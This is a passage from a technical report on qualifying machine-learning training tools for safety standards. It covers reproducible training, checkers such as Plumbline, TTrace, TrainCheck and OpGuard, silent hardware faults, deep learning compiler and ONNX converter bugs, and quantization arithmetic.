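In the second case, 25,165,825 does not fit into 24 bits, so the computer rounds it down and loses the 1. The correct final sum is tiny in both cases, so a check of the final sum alone would wrongly accept the second case. The condition therefore adds up absolute values.

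Computing that sum for every output would take as much work as the multiplication. CertiSum instead collects a few statistics for each row while it converts the numbers to 4 bits. The largest absolute value in one row times the sum of absolute values in the other is always at least as large as the sum in the condition. In the first case above, this gives 12 × 17 = 204, slightly more than the true 193 and far below the limit. If this check fails, the software tries tighter ones, and if they fail too, it recomputes the output exactly by a slower method.

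In training on educational web text, 99.2% of the outputs of matrix multiplications needed at most 24 bits. But for attention and nearly all the weight gradients, which make up 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic, CertiSum skips the check and uses the slow, exact method from the start.

With CertiSum, training was identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for all 200 steps, including the final weights. In another run, on AMD hardware, the number of GPUs and the way they shared the work changed four times without changing any bits in the results, while the loss of the ordinary 4-bit version drifted by up to 4.2%. CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer per step than the ordinary version on larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer on smaller ones. On the larger inputs, it was still at least as fast as training in bfloat16, so a team that has already moved from 16-bit to 4-bit training could use exact sums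 there and still train at least as fast as before.

The proof assumes that the chip's adders keep at least 24 bits when they align several products to add them at once, and qualification would have to cover this assumption. Rhyner and colleagues say that users must validate it on each platform. Exact addition does not reduce the error from converting the numbers to 4 bits.

| Method | What can change without altering the bits | Extra time | Compared with |
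|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | Nothing; the same setup repeats exactly | 2% | Ordinary mode |
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | Batch size, in inference | 62–112% | Standard vLLM |
| Batch-invariant kernels, LMSYS | Batch size, in inference | 34% | Ordinary SGLang |
| RepOps, 8-bit | Type of hardware | 420–580% | 16-bit PyTorch |
| CertiSum, larger inputs | Vendor, number of GPUs and split of work | 12–61% | 4-bit training with ordinary sums |

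### Does randomness rule out qualification?

DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of the aviation standard DO-178C, restricted qualification to deterministic tools, meaning tools that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. Training can meet this definition of run-to-run determinism if the seed counts as an input and the framework runs in a deterministic mode, which adds about 2% to training time in Megatron Core. The objection that a stochastic tool cannot be qualified therefore applies mostly to frameworks running with their default settings.

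A stronger objection is that determinism provides little evidence of correctness. The TensorFlow optimizer that ignored a new learning rate would have ignored it in every repetition. During OPEN-1B's development, its gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to their own 8-bit attention code, which returned a gradient of zero for one of attention's three inputs. A scaling weight elsewhere in the network kept growing to compensate. Every machine would have reproduced the wrong gradient bit for bit. Yang and colleagues also found a logic bug in NVIDIA's matrix library while working out how to copy its results exactly.

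Repeatability still helps a team find errors. OPEN-1B's training stopped and restarted several times, and each time the developers compared fingerprints for the steps computed both before and after the restart. A corrupted checkpoint or a faulty chip would probably have caused a mismatch. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) compares training runs bit by bit to locate such faults. If a run isn't bitwise reproducible, the same mismatch could come from harmless rounding differences.

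Bitwise reproducibility also helps with updates. If a team installs a new version of its framework, repeats an old training run and gets the same weights, none of the changes affected that run, and the team can reuse much of its earlier evidence for that use of the tool. If the weights differ, the cause could be a bug or a harmless change in the order of additions. The test is therefore most useful for releases that are not supposed to change the arithmetic.

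### One seed among many

Fixing the seed selects one of the many networks that correct training could have produced. The team tests and ships that network, so its safety does not depend on the others. The others matter when the team claims something about the training process, for example that retraining after a label correction will again produce an acceptable network.

A team cannot tell from one run how often that would be true. If it trained the lane network with 59 different seeds and all 59 networks met the requirements, it could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such runs would succeed. The seeds have to differ because repeating one would only produce the same network each time. Training 59 networks might be practical for a small vision network, but it is not for a large language model.

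A fixed seed can also make a lucky result look reliable. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which truly fails on 5% of images of road works, and tests them on 2,000 such images. If the networks' failures are independent, the best network will have a measured failure rate of about 4.1% by chance. If the team publishes the seed, anyone can reproduce that network and its score exactly, but the network will still fail on 5% of new images. The team can avoid this error by choosing the network on one set of images and measuring its failure rate on another.

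### Which qualification methods need identical bits

The four qualification methods in ISO 26262 depend on repeatability to different degrees. Evaluating the supplier's development process does not require repeatability, because the assessor examines how people work. Confidence from use does not strictly require it, but it does require good records of malfunctions, and a supplier who can repeat a customer's strange training run exactly is much more likely to find out whether it was a malfunction.

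For validation, the answer depends on what the test expects. Some functions have an exact answer whatever the hardware does. A data loader should deliver each image once per pass, and a network should have the same weights after saving and reloading. Tests for these should demand identical values. For long sums of floating-point numbers, a team usually has to allow a tolerance, and mathematics provides a limit. Whatever the order, ordinary 32-bit rounding can move a sum of *n* products by no more than about

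*n* · 2⁻²⁴ · Σ |*xₖyₖ*|

In a sum of 4,096 products, the order of additions can cause an error of at most 1/4,096 of the sum of the products' absolute values. A team can therefore treat any larger error as a fault without making the computation deterministic.

A tolerance that allows for rounding error can also hide a fault. If all 4,096 products are equal and a faulty kernel leaves one out, the result is wrong by 1/4,096, which could fall within the tolerance. Rhyner and colleagues raise the same concern about testing kernels within tolerances. Rounding errors are usually far below the limit, so a team can choose a tighter tolerance, but it will then get some false alarms. In a suite of 10,000 tests, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about ten failures to investigate after every run. If the sum can be computed exactly, the test needs no tolerance because only one result is correct.

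Training has no single correct network as its result, so a test of a whole training run can only set bounds on the outcome, such as a maximum failure rate for road works. The run does not need to be bitwise reproducible. The reinforcement learning runs that stayed stable with importance weighting are a small example of controlling the outcome without removing the variation.

Developing a tool to a safety standard, as at the strictest levels for aviation tools, adds tests of the tool's own code. Selecting kernels by timing is a particular problem for these tests and for validation. If the autotuner chooses one kernel during the tests and another during the real training run, the team has evidence about code it did not use. The team can fix and record the selection, or test every kernel the autotuner might choose, which could be hundreds. Yang and colleagues offer a third option, a checker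 that analyzes compiled kernels and groups those certain to return the same bits. If the autotuner is limited to one group, it can still look for a fast kernel, and a numerical test that one member passes holds for the rest.

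## Checking training runs against an independent reference

A team can check what its training framework did in the run that produced its network, instead of showing that the framework is correct in general. This requires a reference, a second source for what the result should have been. The reference must not come from the code under test, so a second run of the same framework cannot serve as one.

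Wen and colleagues built Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking language model training, on this principle. Nobody knows the right weights in advance, but many smaller parts of a training run have a right answer. Plumbline checks them at three levels. Lifecycle checks cover the steps around the network's own arithmetic, architecture checks cover the gradients, and convergence checks cover whole runs. The main checks are:

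| Level | Part of the run | Reference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Training text | The model's official template and tokenizer | Same tokens and labels in every row |
| Lifecycle | Loading a model | The original weights file | Identical weights |
| Lifecycle | Saving and resuming | The state at the moment of saving | Identical bits on every GPU |
| Lifecycle | Optimizer step | A recomputation at higher precision | Agreement within rounding |
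| Architecture | Gradients in one step | The model's own published code | Error within four times the noise |
| Convergence | Whole run | The published training recipe | The run followed the recipe and stayed stable |

In its lifecycle checks, Plumbline fills every weight with NaN ("not a number") before loading a model, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. To test the export, it trains for one step at a learning rate of 0. This should leave the weights unchanged, so the exported file must match the original bit for bit. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it catches the fault. Plumbline counts a comparison it cannot complete as inconclusive, not as a pass.

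An AI coding agent chooses which checks to run, but it cannot change the pass and fail rules. A human approves its plan and confirms each problem it reports.

### The gradient test

The gradient test trains the first layers of the real model for one step. It then repeats the step with the model's own published code on a CPU, in 32-bit arithmetic and with one document at a time. The two versions therefore share no GPU kernels and no method of splitting work between GPUs. For each group of weights, such as those of the attention layers, the test compares the framework's gradient *g* with the reference gradient:

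*s* = ‖*g* − *g*(ref)‖ / ‖*g*(ref)‖

The group fails if

*s* > 4 · max(*F*₁, *F*₂)

Here *F*₁ is the value of *s* between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and *F*₂ is its value between a 16-bit and a 32-bit run of the reference. Both measure differences that occur without any fault.

Suppose a group has two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. If *F*₁ is 0.002 and *F*₂ is 0.005, the limit is 0.02.

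| Framework's gradient | Length of the difference | *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.03, 4.04) | 0.05 | 0.01 | Pass |
| (3.00, 4.15) | 0.15 | 0.03 | Fail |
| (24, 32) | 35 | 7 | Fail |

The last row imitates a real fault. When a framework split the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, some weights received eight times the correct gradient because the framework summed their gradients across the GPUs twice. Faults like this appear only under certain settings, so Plumbline repeats the test, changing one supported setting at a time.

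In the tests that Wen and colleagues examined, *s* was at most 3.44 times the noise where there was no known defect, and at least 4.35 times the noise where a step with a known defect failed. These results support the limit of 4 as a guard against false alarms, but they provide little evidence about missed faults because the 4.35 figure excludes defective steps that passed.

### What Plumbline found

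In September and October 2026, Amazon applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of three frameworks and five newly released models, and found 61 problems. The table sorts them by what went wrong. The last column gives a judgement about whether the same kind of fault could occur when a team trains the lane-marking network on one GPU.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Possible for the lane network? |
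|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the official release | 12 | 11 | Yes, as wrong labels or masks |
| Layers failed when split, packed or run with other kernels | 14 | 6 | Only with other kernels |
| Failures depended on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | Unlikely with images of one size |
| Optimizer updates were lost or wrong | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | Yes |
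| Conversion altered the model | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 | No |

All five resumption problems were silent. In one, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore its count of completed steps. After resuming, the loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. In a conversion problem, two frameworks exported Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without one of its lookup tables.

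The lifecycle and architecture checks were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Reading the code found two more, and a convergence check found the other. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the convergence checks, which is good evidence that a stable run with a falling loss can still be wrong.

The counts probably overstate the risk for a mature vision network. Amazon tested models that the frameworks had just begun to support, and 28 of the 61 problems appeared in parts specific to those models. A group of 27 problems, which may overlap with those 28, originated in libraries that the frameworks depend on, so a team that checked only the framework's own code would have missed them.

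### One GPU as the reference

TTrace checks software that splits training across GPUs, using a run of the same model on one GPU as its reference. It reassembles each intermediate result from the pieces on different GPUs and compares it with the reference over one training step. To set its tolerances, it runs the reference again with changes to the input about the size of one rounding error. The differences between the two reference runs give an estimate of how much rounding alone could change each result.

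*TTrace* was tested on reproductions of 11 known silent bugs from two NVIDIA libraries. It found all of them, along with three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. In one known bug, the software looked up the wrong numbers for some tokens. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run by 3%, while TTrace detected the bug in 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers but much smaller in later ones, which helps explain why the loss was a poor indicator.

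The reference is independent only of the code that splits the work, so a fault in the layers themselves would affect both runs. TrainVerify, by Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), also addresses bugs in how the work is split, by proving that a plan for splitting it is mathematically equivalent to the model's specification. The proof does not cover the code that carries out the plan, which can still contain errors.

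### Rules learned from other programs

Jiang and colleagues' TrainCheck learns rules from training programs believed to be correct. It records function calls and weights, looks for relationships that always hold, and works out when each one applies. From a run on two GPUs, it learned that weights must stay identical across GPUs if they are copied rather than split. The DeepSpeed bug that affected BLOOM-176B broke this rule, and BLOOM's developers took ten days to notice it. In a reproduction of the bug, gradient clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

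TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors within one training step of their first effect, while methods that monitor loss, accuracy and gradient size detected two. One of the errors it missed made training stop too early, and the other left some weights out of a saved file. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs.

With rules from five or six programs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2% on programs without known bugs. A user may still have to sort through many reports. For one of the new bugs, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine.

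Learned rules are a weaker reference than an official release. If all the example programs call the same faulty function, TrainCheck can learn the faulty behavior as normal. It also records only a fingerprint of each weight array, so it can check whether two arrays are equal but not whether a gradient is 5% too large.

### The first operation that differs

OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues developed with ByteDance, compares two training runs bit by bit. Engineers choose a reference, such as an older software version, and fix the random seeds, kernels and order of additions so that any difference between the runs is strong evidence of a fault. OpGuard records a fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs, matches the two records, and reports the first operation where they differ.

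A ByteDance training run on more than a thousand GPUs triggered an alert after about 3,000 steps. Engineers searched for the cause for five days without success. With OpGuard, engineers found it in about 15 minutes. The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which part of the program finishes first. It corrupted a few numbers in a gradient and at first changed the loss by only about 0.00001. The faulty kernel had been in PyTorch for seven years.

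ByteDance has used OpGuard to diagnose over twenty production issues. For 11 of them, Zhou and colleagues report that diagnosis took between 4 hours and 14 days by hand and 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The comparison favors OpGuard, because the manual times start when someone opened a ticket, while the OpGuard times are engineers' estimates that start when they opened its display. The OpGuard times therefore leave out choosing a reference and rerunning the training. In its usual mode, OpGuard also makes training take 25% to 45% longer.

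Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace on 20 of the production failures, and it flagged 11. It missed very small errors because they fell within its tolerances. TTrace was not designed for many of these cases, and only four had a version that ran on a single GPU, so the result is better evidence about tolerances than about TTrace's value for its intended use.

But two runs with the same repeatable fault still match, so OpGuard is best at finding intermittent faults and changes between two versions.

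### Faulty hardware

A GPU can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 such incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job with 10,000 GPUs.

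Their system, AEGIS, partly relies on a property of matrix multiplication. The sum of each row of the product *AB* must equal *A* times the row sums of *B*:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| *AB* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Row sums of *AB* | 41 | 93 |
| *A* times the row sums of *B* (11 and 15) | 41 | 93 |

If the GPU returned 26 instead of 22, the first row of *AB* would add up to 45 instead of 41. While the GPU is waiting for other work, AEGIS repeats suspicious calculations and compares the results bit by bit. In total, it slowed training by 0.86%.

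Testing the hardware before training is less reliable, because the faults depend on the numbers in the calculation and do not occur every time. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They put the detection rate of standard diagnostic programs at about 70%. OpGuard found 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' checks. A new GPU can also develop a fault later. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) attributes many of these faults to aging.

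### What a passed check is worth

Under ISO 26262, these checks can support a better tool error detection (TD) rating for the training framework, because they catch malfunctions that a test set would probably miss. They also suit software that changes often, because a team that repeats them on every run has evidence about the version it used and depends less on knowing what changed since the previous version.

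The results do not justify TD1 for a whole framework. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 errors, but these were not a random sample, because researchers can reproduce only errors that someone has already found and understood. Even with a random sample, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the true detection rate is at least about 72%. The case for TD1 is stronger if it is limited to specific errors that a check covers, such as wrong gradients in the functions the network uses.

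Like the exporter's comparison script, the checker is a tool that the team must trust. TTrace has about 3,000 lines of Python, TrainCheck 22,700 lines, and OpGuard 25,600 lines in several languages. All three are far smaller than a training framework but far larger than an accuracy metric. Most of this code collects and matches data, and a mistake there could leave an operation unchecked. The team should therefore require a record of what the checker compared as well as the result.

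Comparing a framework with a reference does not reveal faults that both share. Plumbline's gradient reference and the frameworks it tested are all built on PyTorch. Running the reference on a CPU avoids the GPU's kernels but still uses PyTorch logic that the frameworks share. If no independent version of a model exists, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when Amazon tested it, Plumbline does not classify its layers as correct or faulty.

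Tolerances can also let a wrong kernel pass. Suppose a group has a million gradient values of equal size, and a faulty kernel sets *k* of them to zero. The gradient test then gives

*s* = √(*k* / 1,000,000)

With a limit of 0.02, the kernel could lose 400 values in every step and still pass. If the lost values always belonged to the same weights, those weights would never be trained.

### Checks for a small network

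Plumbline, TTrace and OpGuard were built for large language models. TrainCheck's developers also tested it on image classifiers, including small convolutional networks. Its false alarm rate on the classifiers was 0.65% when it used rules learned from similar programs. Recording the data made training take up to 1.6 times as long on very small networks, but typically slowed training by less than 2% on larger ones.

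The methods should also work for the lane network, and some would be easier to apply. The network fits on one GPU, and a CPU can run it in 64-bit arithmetic as a reference. The team can also train it in 32-bit arithmetic if the GPU does not reduce the numbers' precision internally. There would then be much less rounding noise, so the limit for *s* might fall from 0.02 to 0.00002. With that limit, losing one value in a million would fail the test because it would give an *s* of 0.001.

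Finding a reference is harder, because a newly designed network has no official release. Someone who did not write the training code would have to implement the network from its written design, preferably with a different library. This is realistic for a network with a few dozen types of operation.

The team can check the gradient calculation without a second implementation by moving all the weights *w* a small distance *h* in a random direction *v*. If the gradient *g* of the loss *L* is correct, then

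[*L*(*w* + *hv*) − *L*(*w* − *hv*)] / 2*h* ≈ *g* · *v*

This check tests all 6.8 million weights of a network like Sai Sidharth D's by calculating the loss two more times. It cannot detect an error in the loss itself, and a fault in a few weights may be too small to notice unless the team also tests each layer separately.

The optimizer is easier to check, because a short program can recompute each update from the old weights, the gradient and the intended settings. This check would have caught the TensorFlow bug in which setting a new learning rate had no effect on the optimizer.

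If the gradient reference is too slow to run at every step, the team can run it at the start, after every resumption, and at randomly chosen steps. For a fault that affects 1% of steps, checking 300 random steps gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected step. For a fault that affects one step in 3,000, the chance is only about 10%. To look for such rare faults, the team can train the entire network again on a second GPU of the same type, with deterministic settings, and compare the weights bit by bit. This would be far too expensive for a large language model, but for a small network it may take only another day or so.

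## Wrong output from deep learning compilers and model converters

A deep learning compiler turns a network written in a framework into faster code for a particular chip. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, typically makes programs 1.5 to 2 times as fast, according to *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*, an overview by a PyTorch developer (ezyang, 2025). Teams also use it during training, where a compiler error can alter the weights. After training, a team can compare the compiled network with the original, but whether this catches an error depends on which tests the team runs and how well it can distinguish errors from rounding differences.

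### From program to kernels

*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines graph capture, the first stage of torch.compile. A component called TorchDynamo steps through the Python program using placeholders instead of real data, and records the operations as a graph. It also records guards, which are conditions for reusing the graph, such as the input having a particular shape. If a guard fails, torch.compile compiles the program again. If TorchDynamo cannot handle part of the code, that part runs in ordinary Python.

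A second component, TorchInductor, then rewrites the graph. It breaks complex operators into simpler ones and fuses neighboring operations, so that the chip can multiply, add and apply a function in one pass without storing each intermediate result. It also decides how to arrange arrays in memory. It then generates a kernel for each fused operation, in C++ for CPUs or in the language Triton for GPUs, and an ordinary compiler turns this code into machine instructions.

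Meaning can change at every stage. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* sorts 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled programs give wrong output without a warning:

| Stage | What went wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The graph missed part of the program's meaning | 18 | The program told PyTorch to multiply instead of add, but the compiled code still added |
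| Capture | The compiler reused an outdated graph | 5 | Successive calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 instead of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Rewriting | The new operators were not equivalent to the old one | 21 | A negative setting put a new array dimension in the wrong place |
| Memory | The compiler lost track of variables that share data | 25 | A change to one variable did not reach the other |
| Memory | Code read an array in the wrong arrangement | 14 | A kernel assumed that neighboring values were adjacent in memory |
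| Kernel generation | The generated code computed an operator badly | 23 | A special case used a less accurate formula |
| Other | Precision, compiler settings or external libraries | 10 | A setting allowed the C++ compiler to change the rounding |

In the outdated-graph example, the program kept a counter and returned the next number from a list at each call. The guards did not track the counter properly, so the fifth and sixth calls returned the same number as the fourth. A test that compared only the first call would have passed.

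### A correct identity with a wrong result

Some rewrites are valid in mathematics but not in floating-point arithmetic. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and torch.compile used this fact to replace the sum of a softmax with the constant 1.0. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, found that this goes wrong if the program then rounds the sum down to a whole number. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum can come out as 0.99999994, the largest number below 1:

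| | Uncompiled program | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the probabilities | 0.99999994 | 1 |
| After rounding down | 0 | 1 |

The compiled program gives the answer a mathematician would expect. PyTorch's developers still confirmed the report as a bug, which suggests that they judge the compiler by whether its output matches the uncompiled program's.

### How often the output is wrong

PyTorch's developers marked 296 bug reports as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025, and 138 of these (46.6%) concerned torch.compile. Of those 138, 57 were about wrong output, only slightly fewer than were about crashes. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* contrasts this with an earlier study by Shen and colleagues, in which 151 of 575 deep learning compiler bugs gave incorrect outputs, and concludes that the problem is particularly serious in torch.compile.

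Developers probably give a high priority to silent errors more readily than to crashes, which weakens the comparison. The study's own search supports this, since over two years it found 1,582 reports of torch.compile bugs of any priority, of which 253 described wrong output.

| Sample | Bugs or reports | Wrong output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile, high priority | 138 | 57 | 41.3% |
| torch.compile, any priority | 1,582 | 253 | 16.0% |
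| Earlier deep learning compilers | 575 | 151 | 26.3% |
| TorchDynamo alone | 123 | 28 | 22.8% |

The last row comes from Yuan and colleagues, who studied TorchDynamo bugs that developers had fixed. The study also covered 88 bugs that caused crashes and 7 that made compilation hang. Custom Python classes were the most common source of bugs. In one case, a class defined its own test for equality, and the compiled program ignored it when evaluating "not equal". The developers fixed that case, but such fixes often left related faults in place. The group had a language model write 170 tests based on the causes of known bugs. Of these tests, 23 exposed new bugs in a later release, and developers have confirmed 15.

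The most prominent case involves OLMo, an open language model. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, a torch.compile bug kept OLMo from converging during training and caused a drastic drop in performance. However, the PyTorch report it cites is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", which refers to evaluations run during training. The difference matters for tool qualification because a bug in the compiled training step would damage the weights, while a bug confined to evaluation would leave them intact and give wrong results for a sound model. The case is good evidence that a compiler update can change results in a large project, but weaker evidence that one ruined a training run.

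### Converting a network to ONNX

A model converter translates a network into another format, such as ONNX. It loads the network as a graph, replaces each operator with equivalents in the target format, optimizes the graph, and writes and checks the file. The replacement is often not one-to-one. For example, PyTorch has a single operator that returns the largest value in each row and its position, while ONNX uses separate operators for the value and the position.

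*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 200 resolved failures, half from PyTorch's converter and half from TensorFlow's. Conversion crashed in 112 cases (56%) and produced a wrong model in 65 (33%). In 148 cases (74%), the fault was in the stage that replaces operators.

To see how often conversion fails, the group also converted whole networks and compared their outputs before and after. Conversion changed the behavior of 20 of 1,605 real networks (1%) and 320 of 3,544 randomly generated ones (9%). The faulty conversions shared sequences of operators rather than individual operators, so a team cannot rely on testing each operator by itself.

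These figures depend on a very strict criterion. Jajal and colleagues counted any output difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a failure, whereas another testing tool allows differences of up to 10⁻³. Neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so for outputs in that range, a difference in the last binary digit would count as a failure. Some of the 340 changed networks may therefore have been usable.

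Conversion changed few or no decisions in one test of common networks. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic made the same decisions as the original models on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. TensorRT's default setting, which allows less precise multiplication, changed up to nine decisions per network. Rane also found five converter defects. Two let the export succeed and caused an error only when the runtime loaded the file, so a successful export does not prove that a model is usable.

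Small differences can matter more when a network's output affects its next input. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compares a robot-control network in PyTorch with its ONNX export over 300 trials in each of two groups of tasks. The success rate fell from 56.7% to 33.0% in one group and barely changed in the other (73.3% and 74.0%). The experiment did not isolate the cause of the drop, so it may not be the converter. In a lane-keeping system, steering also affects the next camera image, so comparing the original and converted networks on recorded images cannot reveal this kind of effect.

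### Random graphs and differential testing

Most tools for finding compiler bugs generate random networks and run each one with and without compilation, which is called differential testing. Feng and colleagues' tool, Reprise, has a list of 86 operators with rules for the array shapes each accepts. It builds a network by adding one compatible operator at a time, fills the inputs with random numbers, and reports a bug if compilation crashes or if the outputs differ by more than 0.001 and by more than 1%.

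Reprise found 25 new bugs, 24 of them within one month:

| Compiler | Crashes | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| TVM | 8 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 5 | 6 |
| ONNX Runtime | 2 | 4 |

Developers have fixed seven of the bugs and confirmed another twelve. An older tool, *NNSmith* (2022), found 72 bugs, 17 of which gave wrong results. Such counts do not measure how often users encounter bugs. The number of failure reports is even less informative, since 276 crash reports for ONNX Runtime in one experiment by Feng's group came from two bugs.

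Random testing also misses many known bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* tried five tools on 77 reproducible bugs that gave wrong output, and the tools together found 26. They found none of the 15 capture bugs, partly because the generated networks contained few of the ordinary Python features that TorchDynamo mishandles. Four of the 15 also required a special test, such as running the compiled program several times. Many kernel bugs appear only with extreme values, but tools such as Reprise keep inputs in a narrow range to avoid false alarms.

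### Telling a miscompilation from rounding

Compiled and uncompiled output can differ even when the compiler is correct. Uncompiled PyTorch rounds the result of each 16-bit operation, while torch.compile keeps the extra digits between fused operations. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so uncompiled code for (1 + 0.003) − 1 rounds the first sum to 1 and returns 0. A fused version can return about 0.003. Under Reprise's limits, this difference would count as a bug, even though the compiled answer is more accurate.

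ezyang describes two ways to narrow down the cause. Engineers can test graph capture separately from code generation, or they can use a setting that makes compiled code imitate the extra rounding. If the setting removes the difference, rounding is the likely cause. But torch.compile may also choose a different multiplication method or order of additions, which the setting does not undo.

No tolerance solves the problem for operations whose output can jump, such as rounding down. In the softmax example, a difference of 0.00000006 became a difference of 1. The lane network has a similar jump where it picks the class with the higher score for each pixel, so a team should compare the scores as well as the final classes.

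*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often compilation changes a network's decision, rather than judging individual differences in output. The method adds random noise to an image many times and runs the original and compiled networks on each noisy copy. To be 99% confident that the decision changes in less than 0.1% of cases, a team needs about 4,600 consecutive tests with no change.

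With a limit of 0.1%, the method accepted 817 of 840 combinations of input and compiler, rejected 4, and was inconclusive on 19. The guarantee covers only noise around the chosen inputs, not everything a car might encounter. It also depends on batch size. When the group ran one image at a time instead of 256, TensorRT changed 4 of 25,088 decisions on one small network. A team should therefore test the lane network one image at a time, as the car will run it.

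### What ordinary compilers have

The evidence for C compilers is much stronger. C has a language standard and large commercial test suites, and some suppliers sell qualified compilers. CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute Inria, has a computer-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves like the source program, as long as that program is well defined. The proof does not cover the assembler and linker, which need separate evidence.

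Deep learning compilers lack a complete definition of their input language. torch.compile accepts Python programs that can change their own behavior while running, and ezyang notes that the exact operator sets at its various stages are undocumented. ONNX comes closer because it has a written specification, but its operator set had gone through 18 versions by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) traces one TVM bug to an operator whose specification differed between versions. A team could avoid this problem by using only one version, but it would still need to define how accurate each operator must be.

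There is no established validation suite either, and PyTorch's own tests are a weak substitute. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* started with 341 of these tests, none of which revealed a wrong output in the current release. A language model then altered them using patterns from past bugs, and the altered tests exposed 23 new bugs, 14 of which developers marked as high priority.

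Researchers have begun to prove parts of these compilers correct. *TensorRight* (2025) presents a tool that automatically proves that rewrite rules hold for arrays of any size and number of dimensions. One such rule merges two selections, so that taking positions 10 to 19 of an array and then positions 2 to 4 of the result (counting from 0) becomes taking positions 12 to 14 directly. According to *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025), Google's compiler XLA uses more than 175 rewrite rules, and TensorRight has proved 115 of them in full generality.

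Merging selections only moves data, so it cannot change the rounding. For rules that involve arithmetic, a proof's value depends on how it represents numbers. The faulty softmax rewrite would pass a proof that used real numbers, but requiring identical bits would rule out many of the reorderings that make compiled networks fast. CompCert's developers avoided this conflict by preserving floating-point results exactly.

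Proving the rules also doesn't check the code that applies them, the memory layout, or kernel generation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) addresses the step that assigns a network's operations to a specialized chip. Another approach is translation validation, which checks the output of each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. Researchers have done this for Halide, a language for image processing. Translation validation would suit a safety project well, because the team only has to trust the one compiled network it ships.

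Without such a tool, a team can still reduce what it has to trust. It can make torch.compile stop with an error instead of silently skipping code or recompiling. For a small network, it can also train without torch.compile, though training may take up to twice as long.

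## Quantization and how far a deployed model may differ from the trained one

Converters and compilers should preserve a network's behavior. A team that quantizes a network knowingly changes its behavior, because numbers with fewer digits need less memory and less time to multiply. The team therefore has to decide how large a difference in outputs it can accept, instead of testing whether the outputs stay the same.

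### Scale, rounding and clipping

A quantizer stores each number *x* as a whole number *q*. The usual formula, as defined in ONNX's *QuantizeLinear*, is

*q* = clip(round(*x* / *s*) + *z*)

The scale *s* is the size of one step, and the zero point *z* is an integer that shifts the range. Rounding goes to the nearest integer, and ties go to the even one. Clipping replaces any value outside the format's range with the nearest end of that range. For signed 8-bit integers, the range is −128 to 127. *q* represents the value (*q* − *z*) · *s*.

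To choose the scale, the quantizer runs calibration images through the trained model and records how large the values in each layer get. Suppose the largest is 7.9375. Dividing by 127 gives a scale of 0.0625, and with a zero point of 0 the formula gives:

| Original value | Divided by the scale | Stored as | Stands for | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 19.68 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
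| 2.53125 | 40.5 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.03125 |
| 9.1 | 145.6 | 127 | 7.9375 | 1.1625 |

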